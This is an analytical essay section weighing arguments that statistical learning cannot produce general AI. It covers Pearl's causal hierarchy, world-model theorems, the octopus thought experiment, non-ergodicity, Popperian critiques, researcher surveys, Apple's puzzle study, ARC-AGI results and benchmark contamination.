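The Ingenia theorem is about how long learning takes. Other sceptics argue that data lack something intelligence needs, so a system that learns from data will fall short however long it trains. They differ on what is missing: knowledge of causes, the meanings of words, the ability to cope with a changing world or the creation of new explanations.

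Several of these arguments are about passive learning, in which a system receives a fixed set of data and can't act on the world or request more. Statistical learning also includes reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argued that purely statistical systems "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", meaning AI at the human level. Judea Pearl is a computer scientist who helped to create the mathematics of cause and effect. He sorts questions into three levels:

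| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactuals | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

Answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. At the level of association, P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where we observe x. At the level of intervention, P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody makes x happen. The two can differ. For example, a shop's records show how much it sold when its prices were high, but they may have been high because everybody wanted the goods, so the records don't show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices.

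Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose a factory's log records whether a lamp is lit (X = 1) and whether a pump is running (Y = 1), but not which of them changes first. Perhaps the lamp's circuit controls the pump. In that case the lamp is lit at random half the time, and the pump matches it 90 per cent of the time. Or perhaps the pump's circuit controls the lamp, so that the pump runs at random half the time and the lamp matches it 90 per cent of the time. Both kinds of wiring produce the same log:

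| | Pump running | Pump stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 45% | 5% |
| Lamp unlit | 5% | 45% |

In both cases P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Suppose an electrician forces the lamp on. If the lamp controls the pump, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is also 0.9. If the pump controls the lamp, forcing the lamp on doesn't affect the pump, so the probability is 0.5. The log is the same in both cases, so no method can determine from it which answer is right. A longer log would only make the four percentages more precise.

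In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost all causal models, data from one level do not settle the questions at higher levels. "Almost all" means that if someone picked a model's probabilities at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. They point out that neither more data nor more computing power helps. The theorem therefore differs from results about intractability, which concern problems that a sufficiently fast computer could in principle solve.

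Their example of an imaginary drug shows how misleading observations can be. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of them, and nobody else, develop high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take it, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

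In the hospital's records, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't. But only 25 per cent would survive if the hospital gave it to everybody, and 40 per cent would if it gave it to nobody. The drug looks good because doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to survive anyway. At the counterfactual level, about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate this figure because they invented the whole causal model, but no experiment could measure it directly, since nobody can go back and give those patients the drug.

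### How a learner can find out about causes

The causal hierarchy theorem sets a fundamental limit on what anyone can infer from a particular kind of data. The limit applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't explain a difference between them. People must get their causal knowledge in other ways, which a machine may also be able to use.

They can combine observations with an assumption about how the data arose. Suppose somebody knows that the doctors considered only blood pressure. Then it is fair to compare patients whose blood pressure was similar. Of those who took the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survived, as did about 1.6 per cent of the rest. High blood pressure affects 23.75 per cent of all patients, so if everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be

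0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25.

This answer is correct, and Pearl's own method produces it from the records and one fact about the doctors. A language model could learn that fact by reading the hospital's guidelines.

People also experiment. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of interventions through play, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. A system that can operate the factory's lamp doesn't have to rely on the log. It might force the lamp on twenty times and find that the pump runs on eighteen of those tries. That result is about 1,600 times as likely if the lamp controls the pump as it is if the pump controls the lamp.

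Passive data can describe other people's experiments. A medical journal reports what happened when researchers gave a drug to patients chosen at random, so a machine trained on the journal gets information about interventions without making any. A machine may also learn how to experiment from passive data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert who experimented on a small causal system and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they used the same strategy on systems with causal links that had never appeared in their training data.

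Lampinen and colleagues still expect systems that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies than purely passive learners. They say that hidden common causes, such as resistance in the drug example, remain a problem for passive learners. Pearl's argument therefore shows a limit on passive learning from observations alone. It doesn't apply to statistical learning in general, or even to all passive learning.

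### World-model theorems

Many AI systems succeed even though nobody built a causal model into them, so researchers have asked whether they need one.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that can adapt well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. She has to make good decisions without first going through trial and error. To do this in every such ward, she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

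The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose an agent in the factory bets on whether the pump is running after somebody has forced the lamp on or off. A good agent's bets should depend on the lamp's state if the lamp controls the pump, but not if the pump controls the lamp. Someone who watches enough of its bets can work out which controls the other. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes. They prove both results only for tasks in which the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, but they expect the results to extend further.

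In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that do affect their environment and pursue goals with several steps. They use "world model" to mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. Other researchers use the term differently, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

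In their proof, the agent chooses between goals. Suppose a robot opens a door with an unreliable button. It must press the button 100 times, and it chooses in advance whether to aim for at most 60 openings or more than 60. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If somebody repeats the test with other numbers in place of 60 and the robot changes its choice at around 70, it is acting as though the button works about 70 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every action and state produces a complete model, without anyone looking inside the robot.

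The model's accuracy depends on the agent's ability. Let p be the true probability that an action has a certain result and p̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 5,001 steps must still be accurate to about 0.03. But an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing such an agent that acts perfectly whatever the probabilities are.

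In another test, agents acted in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's conditions did not hold. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to worlds the agent can only partly observe, to agents that sometimes choose at random, and to less general agents.

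These results weaken the objection that a system trained only to perform well must lack a model of the world. If training produces an agent with the abilities the theorems describe, the agent will have such a model, even if no one designed it. But the theorems don't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues say that producing one must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that the same limit applies to natural agents.

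Richens and Everitt add that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one. However long an agent trains on the factory's log alone, it won't reliably know what happens when an electrician forces the lamp on. The theorems therefore support Pearl's claim that intelligence needs causal models, but not his claim that statistical learning can't provide them.

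### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker wants to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.

They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other, so it cuts the cable and takes his place. At first the remaining islander notices nothing. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, the octopus can offer only vague praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks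 how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Guerzhoy has replied with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The simplest explanation of the messages is that they describe a world with coconuts, sticks and bears. An octopus that looked for simple explanations could therefore form a model of that world just by trying to predict the messages.

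For example, suppose the islanders often mention the straight-line distances between fifty places on one of the islands. The octopus could memorise all 1,225 distances, but it could also describe them with a map, which takes only two numbers for each place, or 100 in total. The map would also predict distances that nobody had mentioned. A learner that preferred short descriptions would choose the map, even though nobody had told it that there was an island.

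But the same distances fit a rotated or mirrored map. The octopus couldn't tell from them which way was north, so Bender and Koller are right that some of the connection between words and the world is missing. This gap is still much smaller than a complete lack of meaning. Other messages might fill in part of it, and a single glimpse of the island would settle the map's direction.

The reply also needs evidence that real systems learn such models, since training may never find a simple explanation even if one exists. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The language model developed an internal record of which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered this record, it predicted moves that fit the altered board, even for kinds of boards that weren't in its training data. Othello is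 a very small domain with exact rules, so the study shows only that predicting text can sometimes produce a model of what the text is about.

Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, for help with the bear, and its answer was useless. Chatbots today can give sensible advice, but unlike the octopus, they have read a great deal about bears. The octopus may therefore fail because the islanders told it so little.

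Their argument is about learning from text alone. They accepted that a system might learn meaning if its data also connected words to something else, such as images. The argument therefore doesn't apply to systems that also learn from pictures and sound, or from the results of their own actions.

### A gamble that grows and shrinks

Landgrebe and Smith accept that neural networks can represent very complicated functions. They object that past data are a poor guide to how people and their surroundings behave, because this behaviour is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

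They illustrate the idea with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across many players grows by a factor of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, or 5 per cent a round. But a single player who goes on long enough wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore typically loses about 5 per cent a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

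If everyone starts with 100 euros, the average after 100 rounds is about 13,150 euros. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with 52 cents, and only about 14 per cent of players are ahead. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about learning then goes like this:

1. Training makes a system's average loss small on examples from the training distribution.
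2. This guarantees good results later only if later cases come from the same distribution.
3. Human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so later cases come from a different distribution.
4. So training can't guarantee good results later.
5. So no trained system will achieve AGI.

A non-ergodic process can follow a fixed rule. In the gamble, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin's odds never change. A learner who watches 1,000 tosses can estimate the chance of a win to within about three percentage points and then work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems aren't this regular. They may be right, but then the argument depends on how regular the world is, which we can't infer from non-ergodicity alone.

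The last step is the weakest. What someone learns in one situation can work in another without a guarantee, if the two share enough. Most people who learned to drive in one town can drive safely in another. Richens and Everitt's converse result gives a precise example, in which an agent with an accurate causal model can make good decisions after the distribution changes, provided it knows what changed. For instance, when an electrician forces the factory's lamp on, the log looks very different, but the wiring is the same.

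People live in the same non-ergodic world. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to it "without any preparation", but an adult has had decades of preparation, plus whatever evolution built into her brain. She copes with a new city because much of it works like cities she already knows, and she corrects her mistakes as she goes. Nothing guarantees her success either, but people still learn useful things from experience, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible.

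Landgrebe and Smith could say that people have some other ability that doesn't come from experience. They think intelligence requires the functioning of the whole organism. But this reply would depend on their argument about simulating brains, which non-ergodicity doesn't strengthen.

They also predict that machines won't cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because nearly every long message a chatbot answers is new to it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words. They presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way, and experiments are needed to find out how well systems handle those.

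Existing methods do have trouble when conditions change. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, recalls that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft II, at first couldn't adapt to maps it hadn't trained on, though even weak human players can. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes the related problem that neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on a new task. Training on both tasks together avoids this, which shows that the network has room for both. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, but Erden thinks this becomes impractical for a system that has to learn throughout its life.

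Erden treats this as a weakness of present methods and calls for different ones. The weakness mainly affects systems that stop learning, or that lose old knowledge as they learn more. If Landgrebe and Smith's broader argument worked, it would apply to all statistical learning, but also to human learning.

### Can induction create new explanations?

Deutsch is certain that thinking machines are possible but denies that present methods of learning can produce them. His 2012 essay in the magazine Aeon quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that we don't discover new facts "by inferring them inductively from observation", that is, by drawing general conclusions from particular cases. Popper thought that people guess at explanations and then try to eliminate the errors.

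One reason for this view is that the ideas in an explanation may not appear in the data. Measurements of falling apples consist of heights and times. Einstein explained them by the curvature of space-time, which isn't in the measurements, so he had to think of it. Deutsch concludes that a machine for turning "experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas" could never be an AGI. Since he mentions rewards, he clearly means to include reinforcement learning.

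Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, applies the argument to today's systems. He defines an AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanations, limited only by the laws of physics. His criticism concerns a system's hypothesis space, the set of all the rules it could learn. A language model's network design, vocabulary and maximum text length fix this set. Training moves the model from one rule in the set to another but never adds a new one, so it can't remove an error that every rule in the set makes. Thomas argues that general intelligence requires the ability to change the set itself, which at present only engineers can do.

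Thomas compares language models with pocket calculators, whose functions are also fixed. But an ordinary computer's hardware is fixed too, and it can run any program that fits in its memory. If a language model can write 100,000 words, the texts it could produce include almost every scientific paper anyone will ever write, so it could state a new theory without any change to its hypothesis space. The hard part is finding that theory among so many texts, and his argument doesn't show that training can't help.

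A model that produces a new theory in one conversation usually has no record of it in the next, because its parameters don't change between rounds of training. Thomas is right to count this as a limit on how such systems learn. Developers can partly get around it by saving what the model produces and training it on that later.

Popper's point about data is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that observations alone never determine a rule. Every practical learning method adds an inductive bias, so none works by the pure induction that Popper rejected. Many also resemble his alternative. Reinforcement learning, for example, works by trial and error, which is how AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Sublime describes how it surprised champions with moves nobody had seen before.

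Other systems generate and test ideas more explicitly. In Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, a separate procedure tests the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

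Deutsch and Thomas could object that a faster program isn't an explanation and that people supplied the test. A physicist has to judge whether a theory explains anything, and no simple scoring procedure does that. That need for judgement is a real difference between AlphaEvolve and a scientist, but it leaves open whether a system could learn to make such judgements, for instance from the record of scientists criticising each other's theories.

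Natural selection suggests that a process can produce abilities it lacks. Thomas accepts that evolution creates knowledge, such as how to survive in a desert, but denies that this knowledge is explanatory. Yet evolution produced brains that create explanations. So even if training can't create explanations, it may still produce a system that can.

The Popperian argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt a system that only extrapolates from a fixed set of data, but much less reason to doubt one that proposes ideas and tests them, even if it acquired that ability through statistical learning. Deutsch himself thinks that little may be missing, perhaps only a single idea. He argues that because people can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, the relevant information must lie in the few differences between their DNA.

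## What tests of AI systems and surveys of researchers show

Nobody has proved that present methods can't produce a thinking machine, so people also argue from AI researchers' expectations and AI systems' test results. If a system performs a task, then its method can perform that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the method, too little training or computing power, or a badly made test.

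### What researchers expect

Sceptics often cite a survey in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

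The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 31 per cent those on AI with a physical body, and 36 per cent those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*. That chapter, led by Rodney Brooks, warns readers about this self-selection. If the share who answered the questions on AGI was also 36 per cent, the 76 per cent would amount to about 130 people.

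People could also answer "unlikely" for different reasons, since one may think that a single small idea is missing and another that the whole approach is a dead end. Neither has to believe that thinking machines are impossible. AAAI's chapter on AI with a physical body says that so far "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level agents. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which follow explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at the human level. Many of them apparently expect learning to succeed when combined with older methods.

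O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a much larger group than AAAI did. In the summer of 2024 they invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest chose neither. The questionnaire didn't define AGI. AAAI asked a different question, and the two results are compatible because a person can expect AGI to come from a method that nobody has invented yet.

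The most recent survey is much smaller, with 103 AI researchers questioned by the online publication Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 52.4 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent said current methods are enough, and 26.2 per cent said they might be. Only 3.9 per cent thought AGI could not be built. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6 per cent thought a breakthrough necessary for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts.

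The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the fall from 76 to 52 per cent does not show that researchers changed their minds. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Researchers know the methods better than outsiders do, so their doubts deserve some weight. But the opinions of 130 people who have read the same papers and seen the same systems fail are not independent evidence. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise surveys that treat researchers as experts able to predict the future, because such surveys hide how uncertain and divided the field is. The researchers' opinions are worth about as much as the evidence behind them, much of which comes from tests.

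### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed test of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles instead of published exam questions. They could make each puzzle harder step by step, and a simulator checked every move.

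One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

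Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. On puzzles beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Including the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions made little difference. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In this report's terms, such barriers would be methodological limits.

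Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, published a reply within days. He listed an AI model as his co-author and later said he had meant the reply as a joke, but two of its objections are serious. The first is that long solutions don't fit into the space a model has for its answer. Models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short for this reason. The second concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with somebody else's partner unless their own is there too. The puzzle has no solution if the boat holds three people and there are six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

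The first objection explains only the failures on the largest towers. One of the main models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for twelve disks (4,095 moves) fits within that limit, but one for thirteen (8,191 moves) doesn't. Accuracy had already fallen to zero by about ten disks, even though a ten-disk solution takes only 1,023 moves.

Small slips that add up, as in LeCun's formula, can explain more of the collapse. The test counted a solution as correct only if every move was right. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 0.5 per cent of its moves, whatever the size of the tower, and never corrects one:

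| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The scores collapse even though the model is as good at each move as before. This would also explain why the written procedure didn't help, because somebody who already knows the procedure can still make mistakes carrying it out.

The failure on River Crossing is harder to explain in this way. One model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. The River Crossing failure is better evidence of a weakness in reasoning than the failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with many disks.

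Later experiments gave mixed results. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reported, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, that models still stumbled at around eight disks when they could give their solution in stages, so the limit on output wasn't the whole cause. The same models easily solved River Crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when the puzzles had solutions. But puzzles that large have a simple, repetitive solution. They can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people, which lets two pairs cross together and one pair bring the boat back until everyone is across.

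In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small, non-reasoning language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Each copy of the model received the current position and the strategy and chose one move. Several copies voted on each move, so occasional slips did no harm. Much of the credit belongs to the people who divided up the task. Still, if a failure disappears when people arrange the same kind of model differently, it isn't a limit on what such models can contribute to.

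### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are a better guide, because their inventor, François Chollet, said in advance what they would show. He introduced the first version in 2019. Each task gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find many of the tasks easy. Memorised answers are of little use, because the rules differ from task to task and the organisers keep some tasks secret.

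Chollet argued that making language models larger and training them on more text would not solve such tasks, because this adds knowledge but not the ability to deal with something new. For several years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, however, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with far more computing power.

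Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but didn't withdraw his claim. He wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced the same result. He thought o3 succeeded because of a new idea, which was to search through possible chains of thought while working on a task. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the test's public examples.

His team had meanwhile built a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, but in the team's report of May 2025 the best AI systems scored 3 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95 per cent in a table published with its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's own figure deserves a little more caution than one from the test's organisers, but no plausible correction would bring it close to 3 per cent.

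ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can complete all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent at release, and another system scored 30 per cent in July.

In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The model was the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information it receives, what it can store and how its output becomes an action. The lower score came from a standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps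 from a long session.

A harness can give a model two different kinds of help. If it only keeps notes and shortens old ones, it does what a notebook does for a person, and using a notebook doesn't make a person less intelligent. If it contains hints about the games, its designers have solved part of the test themselves. OpenAI's features appear to be of the first kind. They suggest that much of what the model lacked with the standard harness was a good way to keep track of a long game, more than a way to learn its rules.

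### What counts as a current method

Did present methods pass these tests, or did developers change the methods until they passed? The answer depends on what "present methods" includes:

| Meaning of "present methods" | What the ARC-AGI scores show |
|---|---|
| Training larger models to predict more text | Little progress by 2024, as Chollet had said |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning and long chains of thought | High scores on the first two versions |
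| The same, plus software that manages the model's notes | Nearly full marks on the third |
| Statistical learning of any kind | A series of successes |

Chollet's claim belongs in the first row. The later scores don't refute it, though they do refute the inference that statistical learning couldn't solve such tasks. AI Impacts defines current methods as those that need no qualitatively new ideas, but this definition doesn't settle whether o3 uses current methods. Reinforcement learning and search are both decades old, so o3 can count as a new combination of known techniques or as a new idea.

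The same ambiguity affects the surveys. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3 per cent of the researchers (23 people) said that AGI already exists, but only 19.4 per cent (20 people) said that current methods are enough to reach it. At least three people therefore said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough. Perhaps they count the newest systems as a breakthrough beyond those methods, or they answered carelessly.

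In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he would bet there is another new architecture to find. Altman expected it to be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. Marcus takes this as a concession, but Altman could expect a better architecture without believing that AGI needs one. Even if he did believe that, the new architecture would probably still be a neural network that learns from data, so he would be conceding a limit of transformers, not of statistical learning.

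The AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever makes a similar distinction more clearly. Transformer quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He expects that new ideas will be needed and that they will use the computing power scaling provided.

Sceptics and optimists can both avoid being proved wrong by changing what counts as the current method. Sceptics can say after every success that the method was new, and optimists can count every new invention as part of the current approach. A prediction about a method is useful only if the forecaster names the method beforehand, as Chollet did.

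### Contaminated and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith raise a different objection to arguments from test scores. They say that many scores don't measure ability. Language models' training text often includes the questions and answers from public tests, which researchers call contamination, so scores on those tests partly measure memory.

One way to detect contamination is to hide a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Somebody who knows the subject can work out the right answer but can't know which wrong ones the examiner chose. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2024 study in which some commercial models often supplied the missing wrong answer. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all circumstances.

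Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked. Companies used to announce their scores on it whenever they released a new model, and the best scores were near 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting its results in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Its staff also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions.

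Landgrebe and Smith present both findings as reasons to distrust high scores. Memorised solutions do inflate scores, but a test that rejects correct work lowers them. If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84 per cent. Anyone who saw scores level off just below that figure might have mistaken the test's limit for a limit of language models.

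A later version, SWE-bench Pro, includes problems from private software that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith concede that part of the gap exists because the new problems are longer and harder. To measure the effect of memory alone, researchers need old and new questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of the old questions right and 60 per cent of the new ones. If it answers every memorised question correctly and 60 per cent of the rest, it has memorised half of the old set, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Memorisation then inflates the old score but does not explain the 60 per cent on the new questions.

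Companies can also inflate a score by choosing what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 19 points above the versions' true level.

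Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems with Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They go too far when they attribute high scores in general to contamination, because their own sources show only that contamination can rarely be ruled out. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they accept that flawed tests weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not make a case against it.

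They still expect that constantly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with what is absent from their training, and they write that *The Illusion of Thinking* already makes this obvious. But one of the puzzles in that paper is the Tower of Hanoi, which is an odd example of unfamiliar material because it appears in many programming textbooks. The ARC-AGI tests are closer to what they ask for, since they include secret tasks and the third version has a new format. Scores on these tests have risen steeply, so models haven't failed them as predicted. However, developers can prepare by training models on large numbers of similar puzzles, so a high score doesn't show that a model can deal with anything new.

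### Research questions without published answers

Contamination is less of a worry when nobody has published the answer. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents are AI systems that can run programs and work through a long task on their own. These agents, based on the model Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one case with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

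This is very different from a score of 99.9 per cent. A game on ARC-AGI-3 has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. A program can check whether the player has won, but no program can check whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether its evidence supports the conclusion. Reinforcement learning works best where such checks exist, so models trained this way may well become good at engineering sooner than at scientific judgement. Landgrebe and Smith, too, say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their output.

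Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. The judges had also worked on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Rejection is also normal in research, since NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of the papers people submit. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same questions and the same amount of time, and would not tell the judges which results came from people. Even with these reservations, the study is evidence against the view that AI systems with high test scores are already thinking machines, because research is one of the intellectual tasks people perform. It is much weaker evidence about whether the method will keep failing.

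### What a methodological limit would look like

A failure is evidence of a methodological limit if it persists while other things change. Suppose researchers measure how often two kinds of system fail at some task as they increase the computing power used in training:

| Computing power | Errors of system A | Errors of system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 25% | 22.5% |
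| 1,000 | 22.5% | 16.9% |

With each tenfold increase in resources, system A improves by half as much as the time before, so its errors approach 20 per cent. System B loses a quarter of its remaining errors each time, so they approach zero. B faces a resource limit, because each improvement takes ten times the resources of the last. A may have a methodological limit. Nobody could have told the two systems apart after the first two measurements.

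Even a clear floor like A's can have other causes. Some of the questions may be impossible, as they were in River Crossing, or the marking may be wrong, as it was in SWE-bench Verified. So researchers have to check that people can pass the same test under the same conditions. The floor may also come from the data or the training method, in which case it will move when those change.

The first ARC-AGI test shows why testing for a limit on language models requires varying more than their scale. From 2020 to 2024, models grew enormously but their scores hardly changed. This apparent limit disappeared when developers changed the training and let the models reason at length. The flat scores were evidence of, at most, a limit on one way of training and using these models.

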